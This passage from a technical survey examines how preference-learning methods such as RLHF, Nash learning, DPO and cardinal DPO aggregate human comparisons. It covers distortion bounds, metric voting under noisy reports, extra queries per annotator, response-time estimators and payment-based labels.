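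A developer can break the match through ordinary choices, such as filtering the candidates before annotators see them, changing the randomness of the sampling, or reusing comparisons of another model's answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an online version of its method that generates new text during training, but only to control the distance from the reference. The preference information still comes from a fixed set of older pairs.

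For long answers, B can be large even if two models seem similar, because log ratios add up over tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time. If one model gives every token of a 500-token answer 5% more probability than the other, the log ratio is about 24. At β = 4.6, β × B is then about 112. A sampling method that never picks unlikely tokens makes the ratio infinite for some answers. So the matched case is easy to arrange but fragile, and the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful. RLHF may actually lose much less than the bound allows, since the bound covers the worst population.

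*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates a mismatch in prompts from a mismatch in policies, and B measures only the second. The problem can arise even when people agree. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* makes the more general point that a low average error guarantees accurate rewards only where the training data have good coverage, and optimisation can move a policy away from those areas.

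### Pairs that aren't independent

Even a good match between the distributions isn't enough if the two answers in a pair depend on each other. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is unbounded for leaderboards with such pairs, and this result also applies to RLHF when there is no effective limit on the model's distance from its starting point.

The construction is a chain of options for three equally large groups. Everyone values the first option at one third. At each step, the group that likes the current option most drops to zero utility under the new one, and each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. Two thirds of people prefer the new option, and their gains are just large enough for it to win more than half of the comparisons, even though average utility is lower.

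At β = 4.6, the second option has utility 0 for one group and 0.49 for each of the others. It wins 50.7% of comparisons with the first, although its average utility is 0.326 instead of 0.333. The average falls to 0.25 by the fifth option and eventually approaches zero. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted score rises at every step and RLHF chooses the last option. However, the average utility declines slowly, taking about 250 options to fall by a factor of ten, by a rough calculation.

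The reference policy in this construction is uniform, and every option appears about equally often in the data, except the two at the ends, which appear about half as often. The log density ratio is therefore never much more than ln 2. A developer who compared each version of a model only with the previous one would collect data like this. Nash learning's bound is still K, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

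### The same comparison with accurate reports

This ranking of methods depends on noisy choices. With accurate reports, neither RLHF nor Nash learning has a finite guarantee.

Suppose there are three equal groups that each care only about their own favourite answer, and everyone ranks a compromise second but gets almost no value from it. If people report their preferences accurately, the compromise wins two thirds of its comparisons with each favourite. RLHF and Nash learning then both select it when the model can move any distance from its starting point, although any favourite would give an average utility of one third. If people instead make Bradley–Terry choices at β = 4.6, those who barely prefer the compromise pick it only about half the time. Each favourite then wins about 66% of its comparisons with the compromise, so neither method selects the compromise.

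Assuming linear utilities doesn't change the comparison, because the example satisfies all the conditions of Ge and colleagues if the four answers are four pure features. Their bounds apply to rules designed for their model, which has no reference policy, and give no guarantee for RLHF or Nash learning.

With accurate reports, researchers can still compare methods by which axioms they satisfy, or by testing them on a population whose utilities are known. Brodkey and colleagues ran such a test using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, always choosing the coffee that person had rated higher and breaking ties at random. They then measured average utility on held-out ratings. Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, extends Nash learning by giving people different lotteries depending on which groups they belong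 to, such as age groups or coffee experts. Under the noisy model, it guarantees K for each group separately, even if the groups overlap.

With accurate reports, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 for the groupwise method and 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. An untrained lottery that gave each coffee the same probability did better than Nash learning, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. With noisy choices at β = 4, the two trained methods scored almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.27. Losing the theoretical guarantee therefore made little difference for these coffee drinkers, but measuring this required ratings, which comparison data don't include.

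## Voters and candidates as points in space, under both assumptions

Ge et al. and Gölz et al. make different assumptions about both utilities and reports. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They keep one model of what people want, apply familiar voting rules, and change only the assumption about reports.

### Cost as distance

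*Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) introduced the metric model, in which every voter and every candidate is a point in a space. The distance between a voter and a candidate might represent how many political issues they disagree on. Voters rank candidates from nearest to farthest, and the voting rule receives only the rankings. A rule's metric distortion is the largest possible ratio of the elected candidate's average distance from the voters to the lowest average distance of any candidate, so 1 is perfect.

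The space can have any number of dimensions, but distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. This limits how strongly people can feel about the candidates but not how they can rank them, since every possible set of rankings fits some arrangement of points. Let D be the distance between candidates W and X. No voter's distance to W can exceed their distance to X by more than D. Anyone who prefers W must also be at least D/2 from X, because their distances to the two candidates add up to at least D and the distance to X is the longer one.

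Suppose a share q of voters prefers W to X. Then X costs at least qD/2 on average, and W costs at most (1 − q)D more than X. The ratio of their costs is therefore at most

1 + 2(1 − q)/q.

This is 3 when the vote is tied and about 2.3 when 60% prefer W, however many other candidates there are. The model also doesn't need a rule such as unit-sum utilities to make people's costs comparable. Shah (2026) notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that a shared space already puts them on one scale.

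### Accurate rankings favour a random voter over Copeland

With accurate rankings, no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3. If two candidates each have half the votes, the winner's supporters may all be halfway between the two, while the loser's supporters are all exactly where the loser is.

Random dictatorship also has a distortion of about 3, although it uses only first choices. Anshelevich and Postl (2015) proved in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* that with n voters it is exactly 3 − 2/n in the worst case. A short argument shows why it is at most 3. Let X be the best candidate, and suppose the rule draws voter i, whose favourite is Y. Voter i is at least as close to Y as to X, so Y is at most 2d(i, X) from X, where d(i, X) is voter i's distance from X. Electing Y instead of X therefore adds at most 2d(i, X) to any voter's distance from the winner.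 Averaged over all the voters the rule might draw, the added distance is at most twice the average distance to X, so the total is at most three times that average.

Copeland, which counts pairwise wins, has a distortion of 5. If its winner W loses to another candidate X, then W beats some third candidate who beats X. Applying the bound of 3 to each of these two wins would give 9, and a more careful argument by Anshelevich and colleagues reduces this to 5. According to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025), no deterministic rule that uses only who beats whom can have a lower distortion. Plurality and Borda both have a distortion of 2m − 1 with m candidates.

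Goyal and Sarmasarkar object to this order because random dictatorship ignores almost everything in the rankings, yet it ranks above Copeland, which always elects a candidate who beats every other by majority if there is one. But even with accurate reports, random dictatorship is far from the best rule. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised rule with a distortion of at most 2.1248, and no rule can go below about 2.1126.

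### Noise that depends on the ratio of distances

In the probabilistic version, the chance that a voter ranks A above B depends on the ratio of the two distances. The main example is the Plackett–Luce model. Voters fill their rankings place by place, as in Alipour and Goyal's model, but with probabilities proportional to 1/distance^θ. For any two candidates, this gives

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + (d(A)/d(B))^θ),

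where d(A) and d(B) are the voter's distances from A and B. This is the Bradley–Terry model with minus the logarithm of distance as the utility and θ as the choice sharpness. If B is twice as far away as A, the voter ranks them wrongly 20% of the time at θ = 2 and 6% of the time at θ = 4.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar derive this form from three requirements. Multiplying all distances by the same number shouldn't change the votes, the other candidates shouldn't affect how a voter orders two given candidates, and moving a candidate closer to a voter should always help that candidate. They concede that the second requirement may fail in real data, but keep it partly because it simplifies the analysis.

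Their results for very large electorates are as follows, with the Copeland figure for θ = 4 calculated from their formula.

| Rule | Accurate reports | Noisy, θ = 2 | Noisy, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least order √m | at least order m^(1/4) |
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 | at most about 3.4 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | at most a constant | order √m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m | order m |
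| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) | at least order m^(1/5) |

Plurality Veto starts from first-choice votes. Voters then take turns removing one vote from the remaining candidate they rank lowest.

### Why Copeland improves

Suppose the best candidate, B, is at 0 on a line and a worse candidate, W, is at 1. If voters accurately report which candidate is closer, W can tie with B when half the voters are at 0 and half are just past the midpoint. The voters' average distance is then about 0.25 from B and 0.75 from W.

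With noisy reports, voters near the midpoint pick W only about half the time, so W gets about 25% of the votes in this arrangement. W can tie only if more voters are nearer to W, which makes W a better candidate. In the worst case at θ = 2, about 59% of voters are at 0.71 and the rest are at 0. Each voter at 0.71 picks W 85% of the time. The average distance from voters is 0.41 for B and 0.59 for W, so the ratio falls from 3 to √2. A Copeland winner is at most two such contests away from the best candidate, so its ratio is at most √2 × √2 = 2.

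Borda improves for a similar reason. Suppose there are ten candidates, 89% of voters are at B, and the other 11% are almost indifferent among all ten. With accurate reports, the 11% may all rank W first and B last. If everyone else ranks W second, W wins with an average of 8.11 points against B's 8.01, although voters are on average about 17 times as far from W as from B. With noisy reports, the almost indifferent voters rank B in the middle on average, and B wins easily. Once θ exceeds 2, many irrelevant candidates can still help a bad one win, so Borda's distortion grows with m.

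### Why random dictatorship gets worse

The proof for random dictatorship requires the drawn voter to name a candidate at least as close to them as the best candidate is. A noisy voter sometimes names a distant candidate, and does so more often as the number of distant candidates grows.

Suppose candidate B is at one point and all the other candidates are at another, one unit away. 90% of voters are at B, and the other 10% are a tenth of the way from B to its rivals. This adapts a construction by Goyal and Sarmasarkar. At θ = 2, the 10% rank B above any given rival 98.8% of the time. B's average distance from the voters is 0.01, and each rival's is 0.99.

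| Candidates | Chance that one of the 10% names a rival | Chance that a rival wins | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.12% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.98 |
| 100 | 55% | 5.5% | 6.39 |
| 1,000 | 92.5% | 9.25% | 10.07 |

With accurate reports, B would always win. Copeland also elects B when reports are noisy, because B gets over 99% of the votes against each rival. Adding voters makes these majorities more certain but doesn't help random dictatorship, which still depends on one person's report.

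If we place the off-centre voters as badly as possible and let their share approach zero, the distortion of random dictatorship at θ = 2 becomes (3 + √m)/2. With two candidates this is about 2.2, lower than the 3 for accurate reports. Noise makes random dictatorship worse here only when there are more than nine candidates.

At θ = 4, this type of example needs about 60 candidates to exceed Copeland's bound of 3.4. At θ = 10, when a voter ranks a candidate above one half as far away only 0.1% of the time, it would need about two million candidates to reach a distortion of 5. Such examples would be irrelevant to an election with six candidates, but a language model can produce millions of different answers.

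### What depends on the probability function

The bounds for Copeland and plurality hold for a broad class of functions of the distance ratio, while the Borda and Plurality Veto results are specific to Plackett–Luce. The result for random dictatorship also needs an assumption about how a voter's errors are related. In the example, Plackett–Luce gives each rival a separate chance of being overrated, even though all the rivals are at the same point. If a voter who misjudged one rival instead misjudged them all, the voter would rank B either above or below all of them. Each pairwise probability could remain the same, but the chance of naming a rival would stay at 1.2% and the distortion at 1.12, no matter how many rivals there were. Copeland's result wouldn't change, because it depends only on pairwise majorities.

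Using ratios also ensures that a voter located exactly at a candidate never ranks a more distant one higher. If errors depended on differences in distance, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the worst case could involve a space of any size. Choices would be almost accurate in a very large space, so Copeland's distortion would again be at least 5. In a very small space, choices would be almost random, and random dictatorship would have unbounded distortion. Copeland would still do better than random dictatorship, but noise would no longer improve its guarantee. Gölz and colleagues can use differences because they limit utilities to between 0 and 1, which fixes the scale.

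### A smaller gain than without distances

At θ = 2, Copeland's distortion is at most 2, while no rule that uses accurate rankings can guarantee less than 2.1126. Noise can therefore provide information that accurate rankings don't. But θ = 2 is very noisy, and the proven advantage is gone by θ = 4, where Copeland's bound of 3.4 is worse than the 3 that Plurality Veto guarantees with accurate reports. Copeland's bound exceeds 5 above θ ≈ 8 and approaches 9 as reports become accurate. The true distortion may be much lower, since the proof treats the two contests separately. Goyal and Sarmasarkar leave a sharper analysis to future work.

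Noise makes a much larger difference without distances than in the metric model. Copeland's distortion falls from unbounded to at most 4.7 at β = 4.6, and the best achievable distortion changes from order √m to a constant. Gölz and colleagues make the same comparison. In the metric model, the triangle inequality already limits how much strong preferences can matter, so noise reduces distortion less.

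### Does fitting intuition support the assumption?

Goyal and Sarmasarkar argue that their results match common views of the voting rules better than the classical results do. They also cite research on real elections that finds randomness in how people vote. That research is direct evidence of noise, but not of this formula or any value of θ. The match with common views is much weaker evidence.

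One reason is that the same reversal occurs with accurate reports if we judge candidates by the median voter's cost instead of the average. Anshelevich and colleagues proved in 2015 that Copeland's distortion is then still 5, the best possible for a deterministic rule, while the distortion of plurality and Borda becomes unbounded. Random dictatorship's distortion is also unbounded. If 51% of voters are at X and 49% are at W, the median cost of X is zero, but the rule elects W 49% of the time. Someone who trusts the intuition that Copeland is better could therefore conclude that the average is the wrong goal and keep the assumption that reports are accurate.

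People may also dislike random dictatorship for reasons unrelated to the average distance between voters and the winner. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, observe that lotteries over many candidates may elect someone most voters find unacceptable and are hard to explain and audit. These objections apply whether or not voters make mistakes.

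Intuition doesn't consistently favour the noisy model either. In the example, Plackett–Luce implies that adding 98 copies of a bad candidate raises a voter's chance of naming a bad one from 1.2% to 55%, which few people would expect. Plurality Veto dates only from 2022, so there is hardly an established view of how well it should perform. Goyal and Sarmasarkar find its poor result under noise intuitive because it ignores most of each ranking. But the same reasoning would have predicted a poor result with accurate reports, where it has the lowest distortion possible for a deterministic rule.

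## One more question per person, and the time taken to answer

The discussion so far has compared rules for aggregating a fixed set of reports. A developer who is still collecting data can also ask each person a second question, show three answers instead of two, or record how long people take to choose. Each of these recovers information that one comparison per person leaves out, but only under some assumption about the population.

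### Indifferent people and divided people

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between answers x and y. In a second population, half the people value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other half do the reverse. If each person compares them once, x wins half the time in both populations. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4.6, half of the divided population picks x 99% of the time and the other half picks it 1% of the time, which averages to 50%. With accurate reports, the divided population splits evenly, and so does the indifferent one, on average, if people break ties at random.

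Forced choice is part of the problem because it doesn't let people say they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats recorded disagreement as a possible mixture of lasting differences between people and indifference that forced choice hides.

In this example x and y have the same average utility, so confusing the two populations does no harm if average utility is the only goal. The confusion matters to anyone who also cares about inequality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher for the first.

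Under the Bradley–Terry model, asking everyone the same question twice would separate the two populations. In the indifferent population, 50% of people would give the same answer both times, compared with 98% in the divided population. This only works if a person's errors are independent, because someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it looks exactly like someone with a strong preference. If reports are accurate, repetition adds no information, so the second question has to be about a different pair.

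### Two accurate comparisons per person

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues assume accurate reports and linear utilities. Each person has a weight vector θ. The weights may be negative, and their squares add up to 1. A question is the difference q between two answers' feature vectors, and the person prefers the first answer if θ·q is positive. The developer can ask questions in every direction of the feature space.

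Under these conditions, one comparison per person is already enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. This differs from the 60/40 example, where accurate reports hide the minority's stronger preference, because the length is fixed here. Someone who hardly cares about A versus B must therefore care more about something else, and other questions reveal this.

For example, suppose the first feature is the difference between A and B, and there is also a second feature. The majority's weights are (0.1, 0.995) and the minority's are (−0.9, 0.436). A still gets 60% of the vote when the question compares A and B directly. But if the developer tilts the question by 6 degrees one way, so that the two answers also differ slightly in the second feature, the majority switches sides. The minority switches only after a tilt of 64 degrees the other way. Although different people answer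 each question, the developer can still tell from the vote shares where each group switches.

The estimator uses this systematically. The developer asks each person about a random direction q, and records q if the person prefers the first answer and zero otherwise. For a person with weights θ, the average record is c_d × θ, where c_d is about 1/√(2πd). It points along θ because q is equally likely to point in any direction. Averaging the records over everyone and dividing by c_d therefore gives the mean weight vector. Its first entry here is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.30, which is B's true lead.

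The number of people needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the error in the mean vector. By a rough calculation, a typical error of 0.05 with 768 features would require about a million people.

Equal lengths serve the same purpose here as equal pools of utility points in the classical model. If the minority cared ten times as much about everything, their answers wouldn't change. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for single comparisons doesn't apply, because it uses groups whose utilities differ greatly in overall size.

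However, one comparison per person doesn't reveal how much people differ. Suppose half the people have weights θ and half have −θ. Every question then splits them evenly, whatever θ is, so the developer can't tell whether they disagree about warmth or about brevity. The developer can find out by asking each person whether they prefer a warmer and briefer answer, and then whether they prefer a warmer but longer one. Each person will give the same reply to both questions if people disagree about warmth, and opposite replies if they disagree about brevity.

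In general, the developer multiplies the two records from each person. The average product for someone with weights θ is c_d² × θθᵀ, where the matrix θθᵀ contains every product of two weights. Averaging this matrix over the population gives the variance of people's utilities for any answer. The number of people needed is again of order d/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. Estimating the standard deviation is harder, because the bound on its error shrinks only in proportion to √ε, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many people.

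Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weight vectors. Single comparisons determine the average of every odd polynomial in the weights, meaning one that changes sign when θ becomes −θ. They give no information about the averages of even polynomials, which stay the same when θ becomes −θ, and this is why the divided populations above look alike. But any even power or product of weights is a product of two odd ones (θ₁⁴ is θ₁³ × θ₁), and two answers from each person determine the average of such a product. Together, the odd and even averages determine the distribution.

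This result assumes unlimited data. For fourth powers with 16 features, the paper's bound on the number of people contains the factor 17¹⁴, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. If each person answers four questions instead of two, the corresponding factor is 16², or 256. For almost every definition of "strong", a single graded comparison, in which people report whether their preference is strong, also identifies the distribution.

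The results carry over to Bradley–Terry reports if each person's errors are independent, but the noise then only makes estimation harder. With 768 features, β = 4.6 and questions of length 1, estimating the mean vector would take roughly 90 times as many people as with accurate reports. Noise helped in Gölz and colleagues' model because nothing else there indicated how strongly people felt, whereas here the fixed length already indicates it.

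The condition on questions is also demanding, because a developer would have to write pairs of answers whose features differ in a precisely chosen direction. Ge and colleagues leave open what a developer could learn from people's choices when the available questions are more limited.

### Choosing the best of three

A developer can also get more from one question by adding a third answer. Suppose half the people value a at 1 and b at 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone values c at 0.5. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, people choose each answer with probability proportional to e^(βu). With β = 4.6, the results are:

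| Population | Win rate in every pair | a best of three | b best of three | c best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Divided | 50% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |

The pairwise data are identical, but the three-way choices differ clearly, even though each person still answers only once. If people chose without error, nobody in the divided population would pick c.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for three-way preferences of this kind in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary of the result, one pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two responses a more egalitarian goal would favour, assuming linear utilities and Bradley–Terry choices. Two separate comparisons per person are enough in Ge and colleagues' model, so three-way preferences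 aren't the only remedy, despite the word "necessity" in Chidambaram and colleagues' subtitle.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the correlated probit model. Each person's utilities for n options are one draw from a multivariate normal distribution, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. Choices accurately reflect the drawn utilities, so the model is closer to accurate reporting than to Bradley–Terry noise. The correlations matter because they show whether people who like one option also tend to like another.

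Pairwise data can't determine these correlations. If all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, and the paper proves that in general infinitely many distributions fit the pairwise data. Best-of-three choices do determine the correlations. Choices depend only on differences between utilities, so with three options each person can be represented as a point in a plane, which the six possible rankings divide into six slices. The share of people who rank i above j above k is the share who prefer j to k minus the share who pick j as the best of three. The shares in the six slices determine the means and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. The method then combines the results from overlapping triples.

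The number of samples required is of order n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and no method can succeed with fewer. But the upper bound also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound is nearly optimal in n and ε, but this factor makes it far too large to be a practical estimate of how much data to collect.

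In the experiments, a model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted their choice between two others. On simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, a probit model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The gains were much smaller on real data. On one set of sushi rankings, the two probit models were right 65% and 68% of the time, while a logit model with no correlations was right 66% of the time. On jokes and films, the best-of-three model did about as well as the logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences, which leave less for correlations to explain.

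Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a menu. The logit model led to a menu of two kinds of sushi, fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model led to tuna and sea urchin, which is divisive but tends to appeal to people who like tuna less.

### The time taken to answer

People usually take longer over a close decision. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate average utility from one anonymous choice per person.

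They assume a drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology. While a person decides, the evidence starts at zero and follows a random path whose average speed v is the person's utility gap between the two answers. The person chooses the first answer if the path reaches +b and the second if it reaches −b. The boundary b measures caution and is the same for everyone. If we ignore response times, the probability of choosing the first answer is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

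For β = 4.6, b is 2.3. In the 60/40 example, the majority, with a gap of 0.1, then takes an average of 5.2 time units to decide, and the minority, with a gap of 0.9, takes 2.5. The minority's stronger preference, which the choices understate, also shows in its shorter decision times.

The estimator gives each choice a value z of +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight w(t) that depends on the time t, and averages over people. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weight for which the average of z × w(t) equals v for every possible v. Because this holds for each person's own gap, it also holds for the population average, however people's tastes vary. For fast answers, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = 2.3, some values are:

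| Time taken | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 |
| 2.5 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | under 0.01 |

With enough people, the average in the 60/40 example approaches B's true lead of 0.30, rather than the 0.11 estimated from the win rate alone. When there are many answers and utilities are linear, an ordinary least-squares regression of z × w(t) on the feature differences recovers the mean weight vector. The distortion is then 1 in the limit, compared with 2.34 for maximal lotteries on choices alone.

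The correction requires more data because a few very fast answers get large weights. For b = 2.3 and nearly indifferent people, the weighted average needs, by a rough calculation, about three times as many answers as a choice-only estimate to reach the same random error.

The developer also has to estimate b from the fastest answers, because how rarely people decide almost at once depends mainly on how far the path has to travel. The estimate converges slowly. In the version that Echenique and colleagues use, the bound on the systematic error with n answers is proportional to 1/(ln n)^1.5, so going from 5,000 answers to a million only halves it.

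In simulations where people's tastes varied, the error of the response-time estimator kept falling as the sample grew, while the choice-only estimator stopped improving. The test on real data used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the weight vectors fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an angle of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6 or 7 degrees) for choices alone. The improvement was small, and the task had only two features, the amount and the delay.

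Some evidence suggests that the decision model fits such data. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports an average error of 6% in predicting choices. It also reports that 95% of observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, although the width of that band makes this a weak test.

When people compare two long answers rather than two payments, most of the recorded time may be reading time, which depends on the length of the answers and the speed of the reader. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent deciding, and name varying caution as a limitation. Annotators who click at random without reading would also distort everyone's weights. Their choices cancel out on average, but their very short times would pull down the estimate of b. Standard preference datasets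 don't yet record response times, so nobody can run the method on existing data.

### Assuming that tastes are symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* needs no extra data because it assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around their mean, so opposite deviations from the average taste are equally common. These deviations cancel, so x wins exactly half its comparisons with y if their average utilities are equal, and more than half if x's is higher. The majority therefore chooses the option with the higher average utility in each pair. The same reasoning works for accurate reports, because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean.

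The method fits a utility function that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible, instead of minimizing the usual logistic loss. The logistic loss is biased even when tastes are symmetric. If feature differences are normally distributed, minimizing it gives a mean of people's weight vectors, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. People with strong preferences choose more predictably, so they count for less.

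With linear utilities, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the mean weight vector but not its length. The direction is enough to rank answers, and in training the unknown length only changes the effective strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Earlier methods of similar generality had rates like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, so halving the error with 16 features would take 65,536 times as much data.

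When the method was tested on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry, the angle between the estimated and true mean vectors fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

Symmetry rules out the case that makes intensity important, in which a majority has a weak preference and a minority has a strong opposing one. In the paper's opening example, 70% of people prefer option 1 by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. With M = 10, option 1 is worse by 2.3 units on average but wins 51% of comparisons, so RLHF picks it. The sign estimator would too, because with a single pair it follows the majority.

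### Knowing who answered

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) make no such assumption about the shape of people's tastes. They divide people into types with different reward functions and ask what a developer gains from knowing which labels belong together. Their goal is the average reward. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each type's zero point remains unknown. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards rank answers the same way for every reward function that fits the data. This excludes Nash welfare, which Ge and colleagues can estimate because their linear utilities have a fixed zero.

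Standard DPO in effect replaces the average of σ(gap) over people with σ of the average gap. The leading part of the error depends on how much the gaps vary between people, which anonymous single labels don't reveal. With a second label from each person, Shirali and colleagues can correct the DPO objective to first order. The correction is still approximate, but it requires knowing only which two labels came from the same person, not what type that person is.

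If every type labels every pair, an exact method exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when people's errors are independent, the probability that everyone picks A, divided by the probability that everyone picks B, is e raised to β times the sum of their utility gaps. The logarithm of this ratio is therefore proportional to the average gap, which is why unanimous labels are useful.

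In a panel of three majority members and two minority members from the 60/40 example, with β = 4.6, all five pick B 5.6% of the time and all five pick A about once in 18,000 panels. The ratio of about 1 to 990 corresponds to an average gap of exactly 0.30 in favour of B. But the method discards the 94% of panels that aren't unanimous, and it would need tens of thousands of panels for A to win unanimously even a few times. With accurate reports, this panel would never agree, so the method would produce no information.

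Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss for training a policy directly can use the discarded labels. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which takes more compute and storage.

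## Asking annotators how much better an answer is

A developer can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much money they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They argue that training needs such numbers and that Bradley–Terry noise is a poor substitute.

### One developer, many prompts

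Their main theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts. It states that no algorithm can always choose the developer's favourite model if it knows only which of any two responses to each prompt the developer prefers.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another more about the second, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they would supply identical data. The algorithm must therefore pick the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

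Whitfill and Slocum say explicitly that the preference in this result is the developer's own and that they don't face a social choice problem. But the arithmetic is the same as in aggregating across people, because under standard axioms a developer ranks models by summing rewards over prompts, just as average utility sums over people. Counting wins can therefore pick a different model from adding up rewards, as in the 60/40 example. The developer can settle trade-offs between prompts by introspection, whereas trade-offs between people require comparing different people's utilities.

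The theorem also assumes accurate reports. If the developer made Bradley–Terry errors with a known β, repeated comparisons would reveal every gap. The missing information doesn't have to be numerical, because even accurate comparisons would help if they crossed prompts. For example, the developer could say whether they would rather have the improvement on the first prompt or the one on the second.

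Ordinary training does make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### Prices as training data

Whitfill and Slocum collected judgements on over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, marked the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. (For part of the data, they instead gave a value relative to a reference improvement.) The labellers said this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

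In one labelled pair of responses to a question about common data structures, the better response is a proper list and the worse one reads "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The stated value of the improvement was 6.34. In another pair, the stated value of a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was only 0.13.

Labellers did not actually pay the amounts they stated. Each item in the training data has only one labeller, so we can't tell from the data how much people's amounts for the same pair differ. On a small separate set, labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

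The training method replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. If w is the stated payment for moving from response y to response y′, the reward model minimises

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

With squared error, if the model starts by scoring both responses equally, an improvement worth $5 produces a gradient five times as large as one worth $1. With the logistic loss, the two gradients are the same size. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data and a constant value for each extra dollar, maximising the fitted reward selects the developer's favourite model. Their experiments use cardinal DPO (CDPO), a version that takes less compute and applies the same squared error to DPO.

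### How well the payments worked

The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training could only adjust the mixture of the two. DPO favours the model that wins on at least two of the three prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total payment.

CDPO picked the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 92% right and DPO 33%, with both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. Without these ties, CDPO was right in about 32 cases and DPO in about 4. This is good evidence that the amounts carry information about importance, since the test was an overall choice and not another payment. DPO's 83.3% also shows that counting wins was usually enough.

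In a simulation, a reward model labeled pairs of answers. CDPO was trained on the exact reward gap between the two answers, and DPO only on which answer scored higher. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. Most of its advantage came from pairs with large gaps. But human annotators' estimates of the gap are much noisier than these labels, so the simulation shows what CDPO can do under ideal conditions.

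The last experiment trained a Mistral model with seven billion parameters on the real payments:

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
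| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |
| MMLU | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| AGIEval | 30.5% | 30.6% |

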